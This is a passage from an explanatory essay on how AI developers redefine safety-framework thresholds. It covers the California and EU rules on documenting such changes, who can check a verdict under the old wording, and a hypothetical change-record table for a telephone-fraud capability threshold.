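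Publishing all this can make a developer look less consistent than one that publishes less, because people can find a redefinition only if the developer has published both versions. If one developer makes five changes and publishes them all, while another makes 20 and leaves traces of two, a critic who counted the changes they could find would think the second developer more consistent. COMPare had the same problem because it couldn't accuse researchers of switching outcomes if they had never specified any. Anthropic's redefinitions are easy to find largely because it keeps its old policies online, so a long list of them is poor evidence that it redefines terms more often than its competitors.

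### Legal duties to explain a change

California and the European Union have rules on changes to frontier safety frameworks, which should make such comparisons fairer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to attach a change log "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date.

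Neither rule requires a developer to score its models under the old wording. California's law doesn't define "material", so a developer that regards a change as a clarification might conclude that it doesn't have to justify it. In Europe, signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the change log.

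A developer can also keep its best-known policy separate from the document it writes for the law. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the definitions in laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. If the legal duty covers only the separate document, Anthropic could rewrite a threshold in its main policy without owing California an explanation. (On timing, its own policy is stricter than the 30 days that the law allows.)

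Neither California nor the EU seems to have publicly penalized a developer for changing its framework with a poor explanation or none. The California complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned compliance with a framework, not a change to one. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

### Who else can apply the old wording

Even when the change log is complete, the developer still decides whether its model had crossed the old threshold. Outsiders can often read the old text, but to decide independently they also need the evidence, which often isn't public.

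Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who receive its Risk Reports almost unredacted. They must know the field, have no financial interest in the company, and be free to publish their disagreements. But Anthropic must arrange a full review only once it has itself concluded that a model crosses its AI research threshold. People outside the company have most reason to want a second opinion when the developer says a model has not crossed a threshold, and in that case a review happens only if the company chooses to arrange one or its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

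The policy asks reviewers to assess the report's reasoning and redactions. It doesn't ask them to also apply a threshold's earlier wording, though they could easily do so. They can't reveal confidential evidence, but a verdict such as "crossed under the April wording, not crossed under the May wording" would reveal very little. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, as they did when METR calculated the 1.97 figure from Anthropic's private data.

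Access to documents isn't enough to test claims made under some old definitions. A reviewer who has 30 days to read a report, as under Anthropic's policy, can't run the kind of trial that testing the junior-researcher threshold would require.

Employees are in a better position. Anthropic shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. It also commissions a compliance review about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Other developers offer less. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

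A public authority could also apply the old wording long after a change. Under Senate Bill 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retained information would help an investigator only if it included the relevant evidence. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work. If evaluators are in place when a definition changes, they can record what the company knew at the time, which is otherwise very hard to establish later.

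### A record for each change

A developer could put most of what outsiders need on a single page. Here is how a hypothetical developer might fill it in after changing its threshold for AI that can commit fraud by telephone:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Old wording | A model crosses the threshold if, in a test of at least 200 simulated calls, it gets a password in 10% of calls or more. |
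| New wording | The same, but only passwords that open the volunteer's test account count. |
| Reason | Some volunteers invented a password to end the call. |
| Evidence known at the time | We had scored 200 calls under the old wording and knew that the model had crossed. We had read the transcripts and suspected that some passwords were false. |
| Result under both | Old: 26 of 200 calls (13%), crossed. New: 15 of 200 (7.5%), not crossed. |
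| Next test | An outside tester will make 800 calls to new volunteers and score them under both wordings. We will say that the model is below the new threshold only if 60 calls or fewer produce a working password. |

If the developer claimed that this model was below its fraud threshold, the fifth entry shows that the claim was false under the old wording. The new wording is sensible, because a made-up password is no use to a thief. But the developer chose it after reading the transcripts, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would get 15 or fewer working passwords in about one in seven tests of 200 calls each.

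The next test is much harder to pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 10% would get 60 or fewer in only about one test in 100. The developer also risks failing, because even if the true rate is 7.5%, the figure from the first test, the model would fail nearly half the time. Until the results are in, the developer should keep the safeguards that the old threshold required.

The fourth entry is the hardest for outsiders to check, since only the developer knows what it had seen. It is still worth asking for, because an employee or a dated file could later expose a false answer as a lie about the facts.
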